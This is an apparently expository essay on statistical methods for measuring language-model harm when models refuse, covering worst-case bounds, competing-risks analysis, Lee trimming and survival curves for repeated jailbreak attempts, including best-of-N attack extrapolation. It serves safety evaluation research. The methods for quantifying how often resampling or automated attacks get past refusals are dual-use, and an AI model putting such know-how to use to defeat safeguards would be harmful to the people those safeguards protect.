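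The same reasoning applies to scores. If the judge rates harm from 1 to 5, a formula in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) puts the average in a range 4 × 0.96 = 3.84 points wide.

Mistakes by the judge widen the range comparatively little. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on a model rater's error rates to set limits on how common the rated feature is. If the judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless ones, the true harmful share among the 40 answers is between 17% and 31%, and the range for all 1,000 prompts grows only to about 0.7% to 97.3%.

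A model judge can also refuse. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) recorded the refusals of 25 model judges separately from their unusable output. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time when asked which of two passages was more relevant to a topic, and gave unusable output another 22.4% of the time. If a judge left 10 of the 40 answers ungraded, the range would widen by one point.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that both of the usual shortcuts, dropping refusals and scoring them like other replies, can mislead on real data. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room, and had seven automatic judges score the replies for bias. Only Llama 3.1 refused. In one of two datasets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping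 the refusals hid this difference. Scoring them was worse, because the more discriminating judges rated most refusals as unbiased, which made the model appear to treat North Koreans better even though it refused prompts about them more often. One judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included.

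Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the answers. Readers can also use those rates to see how wide the worst-case ranges are: across the three models, 24 points for North Koreans and 11 for Americans. But refusals can be miscounted. In the other dataset, a simple search for refusal phrases would have missed 20 refusals in which Llama's "can't" had a curly apostrophe, lowering the ratio between the groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

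Manski thinks that researchers can still make decisions with a range that may seem useless, such as 1% to 97%, but that they should admit how little they know. One rule he favours, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The statistician William Cochran, by contrast, used worst-case limits for surveys in the 1950s but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned them because they were often so conservative.

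Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, after which anyone could remove the refusals. Publishing brings a benefit of $B$ and does harm equal to $C$ times the harmful share. If the developer publishes and the share is 97%, the regret is $0.97C - B$. If it doesn't publish and the share is 1%, the regret is $B - 0.01C$. A developer minimizing its maximum regret would publish only if $B$ exceeds $0.49C$, as though the share were 49%, the middle of the range. A developer who counted refusals as safe would act as though the share were 1%.

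### When refusal competes with harm

In an agent run, harm and refusal can each occur at any step. We can model every run as having two latent (unobserved) times. $T_H$ is the step at which the agent would first cause harm if it never refused, and $T_R$ is the step at which it would refuse if it never caused harm. The evaluator sees only the earlier time and whether the event was harm or refusal.

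If the agent recognises dangerous tasks, it may refuse early in the same runs in which harm would have come early. An evaluator might hope to detect such a link by collecting enough runs. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. The paper is about causes of death. Let $Q_j(t)$ be the chance of surviving to age $t$ and later dying of cause $j$, which researchers can estimate from the deaths they observe. Then define

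$$r_j(t) = \frac{-Q_j'(t)}{\sum_i Q_i(t)}, \qquad H_j(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t r_j(x)\,dx\right)$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance of being alive at age $t$, so $r_j(t)$ is the rate of death from cause $j$ among the living. Tsiatis treats each $H_j$ as the survival function of a latent time that is independent of all the others, and shows that this model reproduces every observed $Q_j$ exactly, whatever the true dependence between the times. A good fit between this model and the data is therefore no evidence that the times are independent.

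The resulting error can be large. One example in the paper has two causes of death, with the joint survival function $\exp(-0.1t_1 - 0.2t_2 - 0.1t_1t_2)$. If only the first cause existed, 61% of individuals would survive to age 5. An otherwise correct calculation that assumed the two causes were independent would give 17%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator starts 200 agent runs. The agent refuses 150 of them at step 1, before acting. Of the other 50, 12 cause harm by step 5 and 38 reach that point without harm or refusal. The evaluator would see these same results whether none, 36 or all 150 of the refused runs would have caused harm by step 5.

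Bounds that the epidemiologist Peterson published in 1976 show how far the data go:

$$P(\text{harm observed by } t) \le P(T_H \le t) \le P(\text{harm or refusal observed by } t)$$

If the evaluator observes harm by step $t$, then $T_H$ is at most $t$, so the chance that $T_H$ is at most $t$ is no smaller than the chance of observing harm by step $t$. If $T_H$ is at most $t$, the run must have ended by step $t$, either in that harm or in an earlier refusal, so the chance that $T_H$ is at most $t$ is no larger than the chance that the run has ended by step $t$. For the 200 runs, the chance of harm by step 5 if there were no refusals lies between 6% (12/200) and 81% (162/200). Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, note that nobody can improve on these bounds from the observed data alone.

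Assuming independence gives 12 out of 50, or 24%. This assumption is not always cautious. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, describes a case in which two kinds of failure occur at constant rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ among units still running. If the latent time of the first kind also has a constant rate, that rate can be any value that is at least $\lambda_1$ but less than $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. Assuming independence gives $\lambda_1$, the most optimistic value. If harm occurs at 5% per unit of time and refusal at 30%, the true rate of harm could be nearly seven times the estimate. In Tsiatis's example, by contrast, assuming independence overstated the danger.

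Lindqvist also discusses preventive maintenance, which closely parallels refusal. A maintenance crew may replace a part before it fails, and the crew usually knows something about the part's condition, so the replacement time is related to when the part would have failed. One proposed solution, random signs censoring, assumes that the crew's chance of stepping in before the failure does not depend on when the failure would have come. Analysts can then recover the distribution of failure times. But for an agent that refuses only at step 1, if at all, this amounts to assuming that refused runs resemble the others, and the estimate is again 24%.

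Splitting the runs by type of task does not narrow the overall range, because the bounds for the separate types average out to the bounds for all runs. Willems and colleagues get narrower bounds without assuming anything about censoring, but they do assume a formula for how the characteristics of each case affect its chance of an event by a given time, and that formula needs to be justified.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

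Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. An evaluator can therefore start with the weakest assumption, work toward stronger ones, and stop at the first that seems hard to believe.

A mild assumption is that harm never becomes less likely as the stress level rises. If an evaluator tests only plain requests and 1% produce harm, this assumption implies only that the rate at any higher level is between 1% and 100%. A test at a higher level narrows the range for the levels in between. If ten forced tokens produce harm on 60% of prompts, the rate with five must be between 1% and 60%, even if untested. The assumption fails when added pressure makes a model more careful, as extra context did for Claude Opus 5.5. It is more likely to hold on scales that change little about the request itself.

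An evaluator can add the assumption that some outside factor changes whether the model refuses but not what it does once past the refusal. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable. In an example from Manski, some patients' outcomes are missing, so the survival rates for three clinicians' patients are known only to lie within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups have the same true rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The second and third ranges set these limits, although the first is the narrowest.

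Suppose that two companies host the same model behind different content filters, and that an evaluator sends each a random sample of 1,000 prompts from the same pool. The first service refuses 600, and 120 of its 400 answers are harmful, so the share of prompts that the model would answer harmfully without a filter lies between 12% and 72%. The second refuses 650, and 300 of its 350 answers are harmful, which gives a range of 30% to 95%. Because the model is the same, the true share lies in both ranges, between 30% and 72%. The combined range is narrower because the filters block different prompts. If one filter blocked everything the other did and more, its range would contain the other's and would not narrow it.

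An outside factor can be too weak to help. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching Gemini's safety setting from blocking nothing to its high blocking level did not significantly change the mix of responses, even though the prompts came from a set known to be harmful. A factor can also change the answers themselves. A system prompt that tells the model to be more helpful may reduce refusals but also make the answers more detailed, so the answers with and without it would not share one true rate.

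Researchers who remove refusals by altering a model's internal activity face the same problem. *Silenced Biases* (2025) uses this method to reveal social biases that models refuse to express. It defends the results by arguing that the direction in the model's activity associated with refusal neither contains nor causes such bias. Anyone using the method to test responses to harmful requests would have to show something similar about dangerous content.

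Data can sometimes refute an assumption about an outside factor. If one service gave a range of 10% to 40% and the other 50% to 90%, they could not share a true rate. For latent times, *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) states that no restriction that makes the results more informative can be tested. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) finds an exception. It assumes that the dependence between the times belongs to a particular mathematical family and that some factors have no direct effect on particular events. Together, these restrictions determine the strength of the dependence and can be rejected by a test. Passing the test does not prove them true, because other models could fit the same data.

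Assuming that answers are missing at random reduces the range to a single number, the same 25% that comes from dropping the refusals. Manski considers this assumption credible mainly in an ideal randomised experiment, where outcomes go unseen purely by chance. But refusals probably depend on how harmful the answer would be.

A parametric selection model allows for such a link but assumes its mathematical form. The best known comes from the economist James Heckman. Applied to refusals, it gives each prompt a hidden readiness to be answered and a severity score that the response has or would have had. It assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If the severity scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the mean among answered prompts is

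$$E[\text{severity} \mid \text{answered}] = \mu + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve and $\Phi(c)$ is the share of prompts answered. For a share of 4%, the fraction is about 2.15. Suppose that the answers have an average severity of 3 out of 10 and that $\sigma$ is 2. The estimate of $\mu$ is then $3 - 4.3\rho$. It is 3 if readiness and severity are unrelated, 5.2 if $\rho$ is −0.5 and 6.9 if $\rho$ is −0.9. Unless the analyst also has a good outside factor, only the assumed shape of the curve can determine which value of $\rho$ is right.

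A Tobit model is even stricter, because a single hidden score determines both whether a value is observed and how large it is. The language model would have to answer whenever the severity of its answer would fall below some limit, and refuse otherwise. The analyst would then have to estimate the upper 96% of the severity distribution from the lowest 4%.

Neither form suits language models well. A model whose safety depends on its opening words may either refuse completely or help completely, a pattern far from a normal curve. A provider's filter may block whole topics regardless of how severe the answer would be. Outside factors are also hard to find. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, looked for one in a study of young people's wages and concluded that everything related to having a job could also affect pay directly. Similarly, a prompt's topic and wording affect both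 whether a model refuses and what it would write.

### Comparing two models that refuse different prompts

Lee was studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The government had randomly assigned applicants to a group that could join or one that could not. Because the programme affected who had a job, and so who had a wage, comparing the employed members of each group would mix its effect on wages with its effect on employment.

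Lee's method concerns people who would have a job with or without the programme. It assumes that the programme moves people in only one direction, for example into work but never out of it. The employed people in the programme group are then those who would have worked anyway, plus some whom the programme brought into work. Nobody can tell who these extra people are, but their number is known from the difference in employment rates. Removing that many of the highest earners from the employed group gives the lowest possible average wage for those who would have worked anyway, and removing that many of the lowest earners gives the highest.

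Fewer observations have to be removed when the two groups have similar employment rates. Ninety weeks after random assignment, Lee put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, although about 54% of people had no wage to report. At four years, Lee could still rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, whereas worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

The same steps work for two language models, each tested on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts. If model A answers 400, model B answers 250, and A would answer every kind of prompt that B would, then 150 of A's 400 answers, or 37.5%, are to prompts that B would have refused. The evaluator trims that share from A's answers.

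Suppose also that 120 of A's answers are harmful, or 30%, and 50 of B's, or 20%. If A's extra 150 answers include all 120 harmful ones, A has no harmful answers on the prompts that both models answer. If the extra answers are all harmless, A has 120 harmful answers out of 250 on those shared prompts, or 48%. A's harmful rate on the shared prompts is anywhere from 20 points below B's to 28 points above it, so comparing 30% with 20% does not show which model is worse. If 280 of A's answers were harmful, its rate on the shared prompts would be between 52% and 100%, at least 32 points above B's.

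Trimming is unnecessary when both models get the same prompts, so it is mainly useful for separate samples or published totals. Paired results could also be used to check whether the one-direction assumption holds. It may well fail, because one developer might train its model to be strict about malware and another about biology. In that case, A's 400 prompts and B's 250 might not overlap at all.

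*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) builds on a version of the method that trims separately for people with different characteristics. The evaluator could trim separately by topic, for example trimming A's answers on biology and B's on malware. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that even within such groups, the assumption that every case moves in the same direction may be too strong. This is a serious concern for language models because, with sampling, the same model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next.

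Even a precise result would cover only the 250 prompts that both models answer, which are probably the least alarming, and would provide no information about the 600 that neither answers. Manski criticises economists for a similar habit of studying whatever subgroup gives a credible single number when policy depends on the whole population.

### How harmful would the refused prompts have to be?

Instead of assuming a value for $q$, an evaluator can work out which values would change the verdict. Suppose that a model fails the evaluation if the harmful share without refusals is above some threshold $\tau$. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the verdict changes when

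$$q = \frac{\tau - 0.01}{0.96}$$

| Threshold for failing | Refused prompts that would have to be harmful, out of 960 | Value of $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.4% |
| 25% | 240 | 25% |
| 50% | 490 | 51% |

To pass the model at the 5% threshold, the evaluator has to believe that removing a refusal would lead to harm less than 4.2% of the time. The answered prompts led to harm about six times as often, at 25%, and a rate that much lower is hard to believe for requests the model was trained to refuse. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful completions to 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' requests. A pass at the 50% threshold would be easier to defend, especially if the model were too weak to help with many of the requests.

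The result for the 200 agent runs is just as sensitive to what lies behind the refusals. Twelve of the runs were harmful, so the harmful share would reach 10% if only 8 of the 150 refused runs, or 5.3%, were also harmful.

The ranking of two models can also change. Suppose a second model refuses 500 of the 1,000 prompts and gives harmful completions to 50. If refusals count as safe, the first model looks better, with a harmful rate of 1% against 5% for the second. If the refused prompts have the same $q$ for both models, the first model's rate becomes $0.01 + 0.96q$ and the second's becomes $0.05 + 0.5q$, so the first model is worse whenever $q$ is above about 8.7%. The two models may have different values of $q$, so an evaluator should vary them separately before trusting the ranking.

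These totals are for a model that never refuses. If refusals usually hold, the risk is much lower. Whatever $q$ is, harm from refused prompts cannot be more common than failed refusals. If users get past a refusal on at most 2% of all prompts, the total is at most 1% plus 2%, or 3%. This limit holds even if failed refusals are not a random sample, but the 2% has to be true of the people who will actually use the model. Determined attackers may get past far more refusals than ordinary users do, and for published weights the figure could approach 96%.

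An evaluator who defends a value of $q$ below 4.2% needs evidence about the refused prompts. Testing the model on benign twins, which are harmless tasks that need the same skills, could show that it is unable to help with some of the refused prompts. Following up a random subsample of the refusals would give a direct estimate of $q$. If the evaluator removed the refusal on 100 randomly chosen refused prompts and saw no harm, $q$ would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, and the model would pass at the 5% threshold.

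## What does asking again recover?

The simplest way to get past a refusal is to send the same request again. A model that samples its tokens at random can reply differently each time, so a later reply may not be a refusal. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that some prompts flip between refusal and compliance when only the random seed or the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) changes. Judging each prompt by a single reply misclassified 7.6% of the prompts.

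If every attempt starts a fresh conversation under the same settings, the attempts at one prompt are independent trials with the same chance $p$ of a harmful completion. The number of attempts up to and including the first harmful one is then a waiting time, which is right-censored if the evaluator stops before seeing a harmful completion.

### A survival curve by hand

Suppose an evaluator tests ten prompts. The evaluator decides in advance to allow 4 attempts for each of four prompts and 10 for each of the other six, and stops testing a prompt after its first harmful completion. Of the four prompts with the shorter limit, one produces a harmful completion on attempt 2 and the other three produce none. Of the six with the longer limit, two produce a harmful completion on attempt 5, one does so on attempt 8, and the other three produce none.

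| Attempt | Prompts still in the test | Harmful completions | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 and 4 | 9 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 60% |
| 6 and 7 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 45% |

The Kaplan–Meier method calculates each survival figure by multiplying the one above it by one minus the hazard. The median waiting time is attempt 8, the first at which survival is 50% or less.

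Six of the ten prompts never produced harm, but a survival rate of 60% assumes that the three of them with short limits would also have produced none on attempts 5 to 10. Excluding those three gives 3 out of 7, or 43%. That is also wrong, since it keeps the fourth short-limit prompt only because that prompt failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 45% includes the three prompts for the four attempts they had and then drops them.

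For any one prompt the hazard is $p$ at every attempt, because a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier ones. The chance of getting through $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The hazard for a set of prompts can still fall from one attempt to the next. If half the prompts have a $p$ of 50% and the other half 1%, the hazard for the whole set is 25.5% at the first attempt, 17.4% at the second and 1.1% at the tenth. It falls because the fragile prompts fail early and leave the test, even though the model's behavior stays the same.

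### What a run of refusals rules out

When $n$ attempts at one prompt produce no harm, the evaluator can still work out how large $p$ might be. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 10 refusals in a row, the upper limit on the rate of harmful completions is about 26%. After 1,000 it is about 0.3%, and for large $n$ it is close to $3/n$. A limit of 0.3% may still be too high for a widely used service, since it allows about 3,000 harmful completions if people send the prompt a million times. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, for 95% agreement. That may be enough to label a prompt as one the model usually refuses, but three refusals in a row leave an upper limit of 63%.

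*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so the upper limits are slightly higher, at 31% and 0.37%. The lower limit stays at zero however many harmless replies the evaluator collects. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0, so only the second test could show that $p$ was above zero.

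Nazeri and colleagues get a useful lower limit for rare harm by searching for harmful replies instead of waiting for them. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch is a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the model's token probabilities along its path, and the sum of these products over the harmful replies found is a lower limit on $p$. The search follows a direction in the model's internal activity associated with harmful replies. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the limit is smaller but still valid.

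This method needs access to the model's internals and its token probabilities. It also assumes that the judge is right and that a reply stays harmful once it has become harmful. It can prove that a refusal sometimes fails, but it provides no upper limit on how often, so it cannot certify that failures are rare.

Repeating the test on many prompts helps less than one might expect from the number of replies. Suppose that 500 prompts, chosen at random from a larger pool, get ten attempts each and none produces harm. Despite the 5,000 harmless replies, the 95% upper limit on the average $p$ in the pool is still about 0.6%, the same as with one attempt each. The limit stays there because 0.6% of the prompts in the pool might produce harm every time. Such prompts would produce harm on the first attempt, so the other nine attempts cannot help rule them out. The extra attempts do support a stronger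 claim about persistence, that fewer than about 0.6% of prompts would produce harm within ten attempts.

Repeated attempts can expose failures that a short test misses. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 prompts to four models, first three times each and then 100 times each. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures after 100 attempts than after three. This happened even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always choose its most likely token. Small variations in how a service runs the model can still change the reply. However, replies at that setting may be far from independent, and Broadwater warns that calculations assuming independence may then understate the uncertainty.

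A limit on $p$ applies only to the settings that the evaluator tested, and raising the temperature can increase or decrease the failure rate. In Broadwater's preliminary test of Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, the rate rose from about 5.5% at a temperature of 0 to 7.6% at 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from about 8% at 0 to 3% at 0.8. These rates count every reply that the judge did not label safe, including gibberish.

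### Sixty prompts, ten attempts each

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) presents Kaplan–Meier curves for three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3-4B. The test used 60 prompts, 20 from each of three categories of a standard benchmark. Topol sent each prompt unchanged, in a fresh conversation each time, up to ten times, stopping at the first harmful reply. A larger Llama model judged the replies, counting one as harmful if it gave specific, usable steps, even if the model had refused the overall goal.

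| Model | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | Reported median attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Phi-3 Mini was the weakest of the three models, and its differences from the other two were far too large to be chance. It was especially weak on misinformation, where it gave harmful completions to 80% of the prompts within ten attempts. Llama and Qwen were too close to separate with 60 prompts.

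Because every prompt had the same limit, the survival figure at ten attempts is the share of prompts that never produced harm. The Kaplan–Meier method would give a different answer from plain counting only if the limits varied. The curves also show when the failures happened, with most of Phi-3 Mini's coming in the first five attempts.

The reported medians cannot be Kaplan–Meier medians. Llama's curve never falls below 90%, so its median is unknown but above ten attempts. The reported value of 2 is probably the median among the 10% of prompts that produced harm, which repeats the mistake of studying only the patients who died. Llama and Phi-3 Mini have the same reported median, although Phi-3 Mini failed on about five times as many prompts. Phi-3 Mini's true median is from 6 to 10 attempts, since its survival was 57% after five attempts and 48% after ten.

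Topol also describes the censoring as "informative", meaning that a model that still refuses after ten attempts has shown some robustness. In statistics, the word describes censoring that is related to when the event would have happened, which makes a Kaplan–Meier curve misleading. The paper's limitations section assumes that the censoring is non-informative in this statistical sense and warns that the assumption could fail if the number of attempts depended on the prompt's difficulty. It could not have, because every prompt had the same ten-attempt limit.

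Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell as the attempts went on. A mixture of fragile and robust prompts would produce the same pattern. Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests extra monitoring or resetting the conversation during it. But each attempt already started in a fresh conversation, so pressure from earlier attempts could not have weakened the model. To tell whether a single prompt's hazard changes, an evaluator would have to keep testing the prompt after its first failure and compare early attempts with late ones.

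### Predicting the wait for a new prompt

A survival curve describes a set of prompts, but a developer may want to know how many times a particular new prompt would have to be sent to get an unsafe response. Davidov and colleagues call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling and predict a lower bound on it for each prompt. With a 90% target, the number should be at or above the predicted bound for 90% of new prompts.

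They begin by collecting 500 responses to each prompt in a training set. A smaller language model learns from these to predict the chance $p(x)$ of an unsafe response from the text of prompt $x$. If attempts are independent, that chance determines the whole distribution of waiting times, including $q_\tau(x)$, the number of attempts by which a given share $\tau$ of first failures will have happened. It is the smallest whole number $q$ for which

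$$1 - (1-p(x))^q \ge \tau$$

For a predicted chance of one in 1,000 and $\tau = 10\%$, this gives 106. If the prediction is right, the first unsafe response has at least a 90% chance of coming at attempt 106 or later.

The prediction may be wrong, so Davidov and colleagues check it on a separate calibration set. They want to know how often the first unsafe response comes before $q_\tau$, but they cannot afford enough attempts at every prompt to find out. The evaluator therefore gives each prompt $i$ a limit of $C_i$ attempts, partly at random, and uses only prompts whose limit is at least $q_\tau$. Each of these gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of receiving a high enough limit:

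$$\hat m(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_\tau(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tilde T_i < q_\tau(X_i) \le C_i\}, \qquad w_\tau(X_i) = \frac{1}{P(q_\tau(X_i) \le C_i \mid X_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of calibration prompts, $\tilde T_i$ is the attempt at which testing of prompt $i$ stopped, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-four chance of getting enough attempts, and 20 of the prompts that do get enough produce an unsafe response before $q_\tau$. Each of the 20 counts for itself and for three similar prompts that did not get enough attempts, so the estimated miss rate is $20 \times 4 / 1000$, or 8%. For a 90% target, the method picks the largest $\tau$ such that the estimated miss rate is at most 10% at $\tau$ and at every smaller value. The corresponding $q_\tau(x)$ is the calibrated bound for a new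 prompt $x$.

The estimate's reliability depends on how the evaluator divides the budget among prompts. A partly checked prompt adds nothing to this calculation, so each prompt gets either the full number of attempts or none. The full number is a predicted waiting time, up to a cap. Davidov and colleagues then choose each prompt's probability of being tested to make the average weight as small as the budget allows. That probability is proportional to one over the square root of the number of attempts the prompt needs, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt that needs four times as many attempts is tested about half as often.

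The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data it used, the share of new prompts that the bound covers is at least

$$90\% - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{N}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest weight. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and $\delta = 5\%$, the guaranteed share is about 86%. If the largest weight were 10, it would be only about 72%. The guarantee does not require accurate predictions, although poor ones can make the bounds too low to be useful. Nor does it require attempts at the same prompt to be independent of each other.

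Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, let it write the rest, and had an automatic classifier label the result as toxic or not. The experiment took about 30 million responses. Without calibration, the bounds were lower than they needed to be. A simple way of allocating the budget of responses gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. The optimised way gave bounds that held close to 90% of the time at every budget, and the bounds rose as the budget grew. This is good evidence for the calibration, but when a small model completes a sentence offensively, there was usually no refusal to get past. The method would need many more responses for a large model that gives a harmful completion once in a million attempts.

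The guarantee depends on the evaluator setting each limit $C_i$ before the model writes anything. Stopping early whenever the replies looked especially firm would break this condition. Treating the refusal itself as the end of observation would also break it, because the model's output would then determine the limit, and the probabilities needed for the weights would be unknown.

Even a valid bound holds only on average over prompts, a property called marginal coverage. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are about everyday crime and 100 are about biological weapons. If the bound were right for all of the crime prompts and none of the weapons prompts, it would still be right for 90% of prompts. For the same reason, Davidov and colleagues warn against picking the prompts with the highest bounds and expecting 90% coverage among them. A change in what users ask could also invalidate the guarantee.

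### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker with an automated script can make far more attempts than an evaluator wants to pay for. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a method called SABER that predicts what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once in a large number of attempts. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, $\theta$, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then

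$$\prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} \approx c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where the approximation is for large $N$ and $c$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The requests with the smallest $\theta$ control what happens at large $N$, and $\alpha$ describes how common they are.

SABER estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the number of successes in $n$ attempts at each request. Its most accurate version then starts from the success rate $A_n$ already observed after $n$ attempts:

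$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 80% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts for each request in each of the 12 combinations, so they could compare predictions with actual results. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the main table, although the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true $\theta$, was off by 12.04 points. That method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. In one combination with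 GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4%, and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

An evaluation that stops after one attempt can misjudge which attack is most effective, because some attacks' success rates rise faster than others' with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had a higher success rate by the fifteenth.

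The prediction depends on the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, where 100 attempts provide little information. A request with a one-in-100,000 chance of success has a 99.9% chance of failing all 100 attempts, so it almost always looks the same as a request that can never succeed. Under the Beta distribution, no request has a $\theta$ of exactly zero, so every request eventually succeeds. Some requests to real systems may never succeed, for example because a provider's filter always blocks them.

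Feng and colleagues describe how to extend the model to allow for a share $\pi$ of requests that can never succeed, so that the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%. Suppose half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. The basic formula predicts that 80% will succeed within 1,000 attempts, but if the other half can never succeed, the true figure remains 50%. The evaluator could estimate $\pi$ together with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but in a short test the estimate of $\pi$ would depend mainly on the assumed curve.

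The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in 9 of the 12 combinations tested. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1, but the predictions were still fairly accurate. The remaining errors are more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. The reported accuracy is also for extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, and the experiment doesn't show that it would hold at a million.

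The fitted numbers are also specific to the requests, attack method, model and judge used. Each attempt used a new version of the attack, so $\theta$ includes variation between wordings as well as between replies. Judge errors also build up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful reply would appear to fail on 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

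### When attempts share a conversation

If the evaluator keeps asking within one conversation, the earlier turns stay in the model's context, and the hazard for a single prompt can actually change. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied this with factual questions. Nine models first answered a question correctly, then received up to eight follow-up messages designed to change the answer. The event was the first wrong answer, not a harmful completion, and a conversation that stayed correct for eight rounds counted as censored. The data covered 36,951 turns.

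Sudden changes between one message and the next sharply increased the hazard of a wrong answer. The most common survival model assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn, but this effect varied over the conversation, so the model fitted poorly. Models in which a factor lengthens or shortens the time to the first wrong answer did better. One of them could flag most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms.

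Li and colleagues also found that a larger total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, and they suggest that models adapt. Selection could explain at least some of this. The total can only grow while a conversation continues, so conversations with a high total have mostly survived several rounds, and these probably involve questions on which the model is hard to sway. The same problem would affect a multi-turn study of refusals.

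### Leaving the refusal and doing harm

An immediate refusal can fail without leading to harm. The model might begin to comply and then stop, or give an answer too vague to be useful. Let $e$ be the chance that a reply leaves the refusal, meaning that it does not open by declining, and let $h$ be the chance of a harmful completion once it has. In this section $h$ is a single number and not the hazard function. If a reply that opens with a refusal never goes on to give harmful help, every harmful completion must first leave the refusal, so the rule for conditional probability gives

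$$p = P(\text{leaves}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{leaves}) = e \times h$$

Two models that each refuse 99 of every 100 attempts can differ a hundredfold in $p$. A model that does harm in all the attempts it doesn't refuse has a $p$ of 1%, while one that does harm in only 1 of every 100 such attempts has a $p$ of 0.01%.

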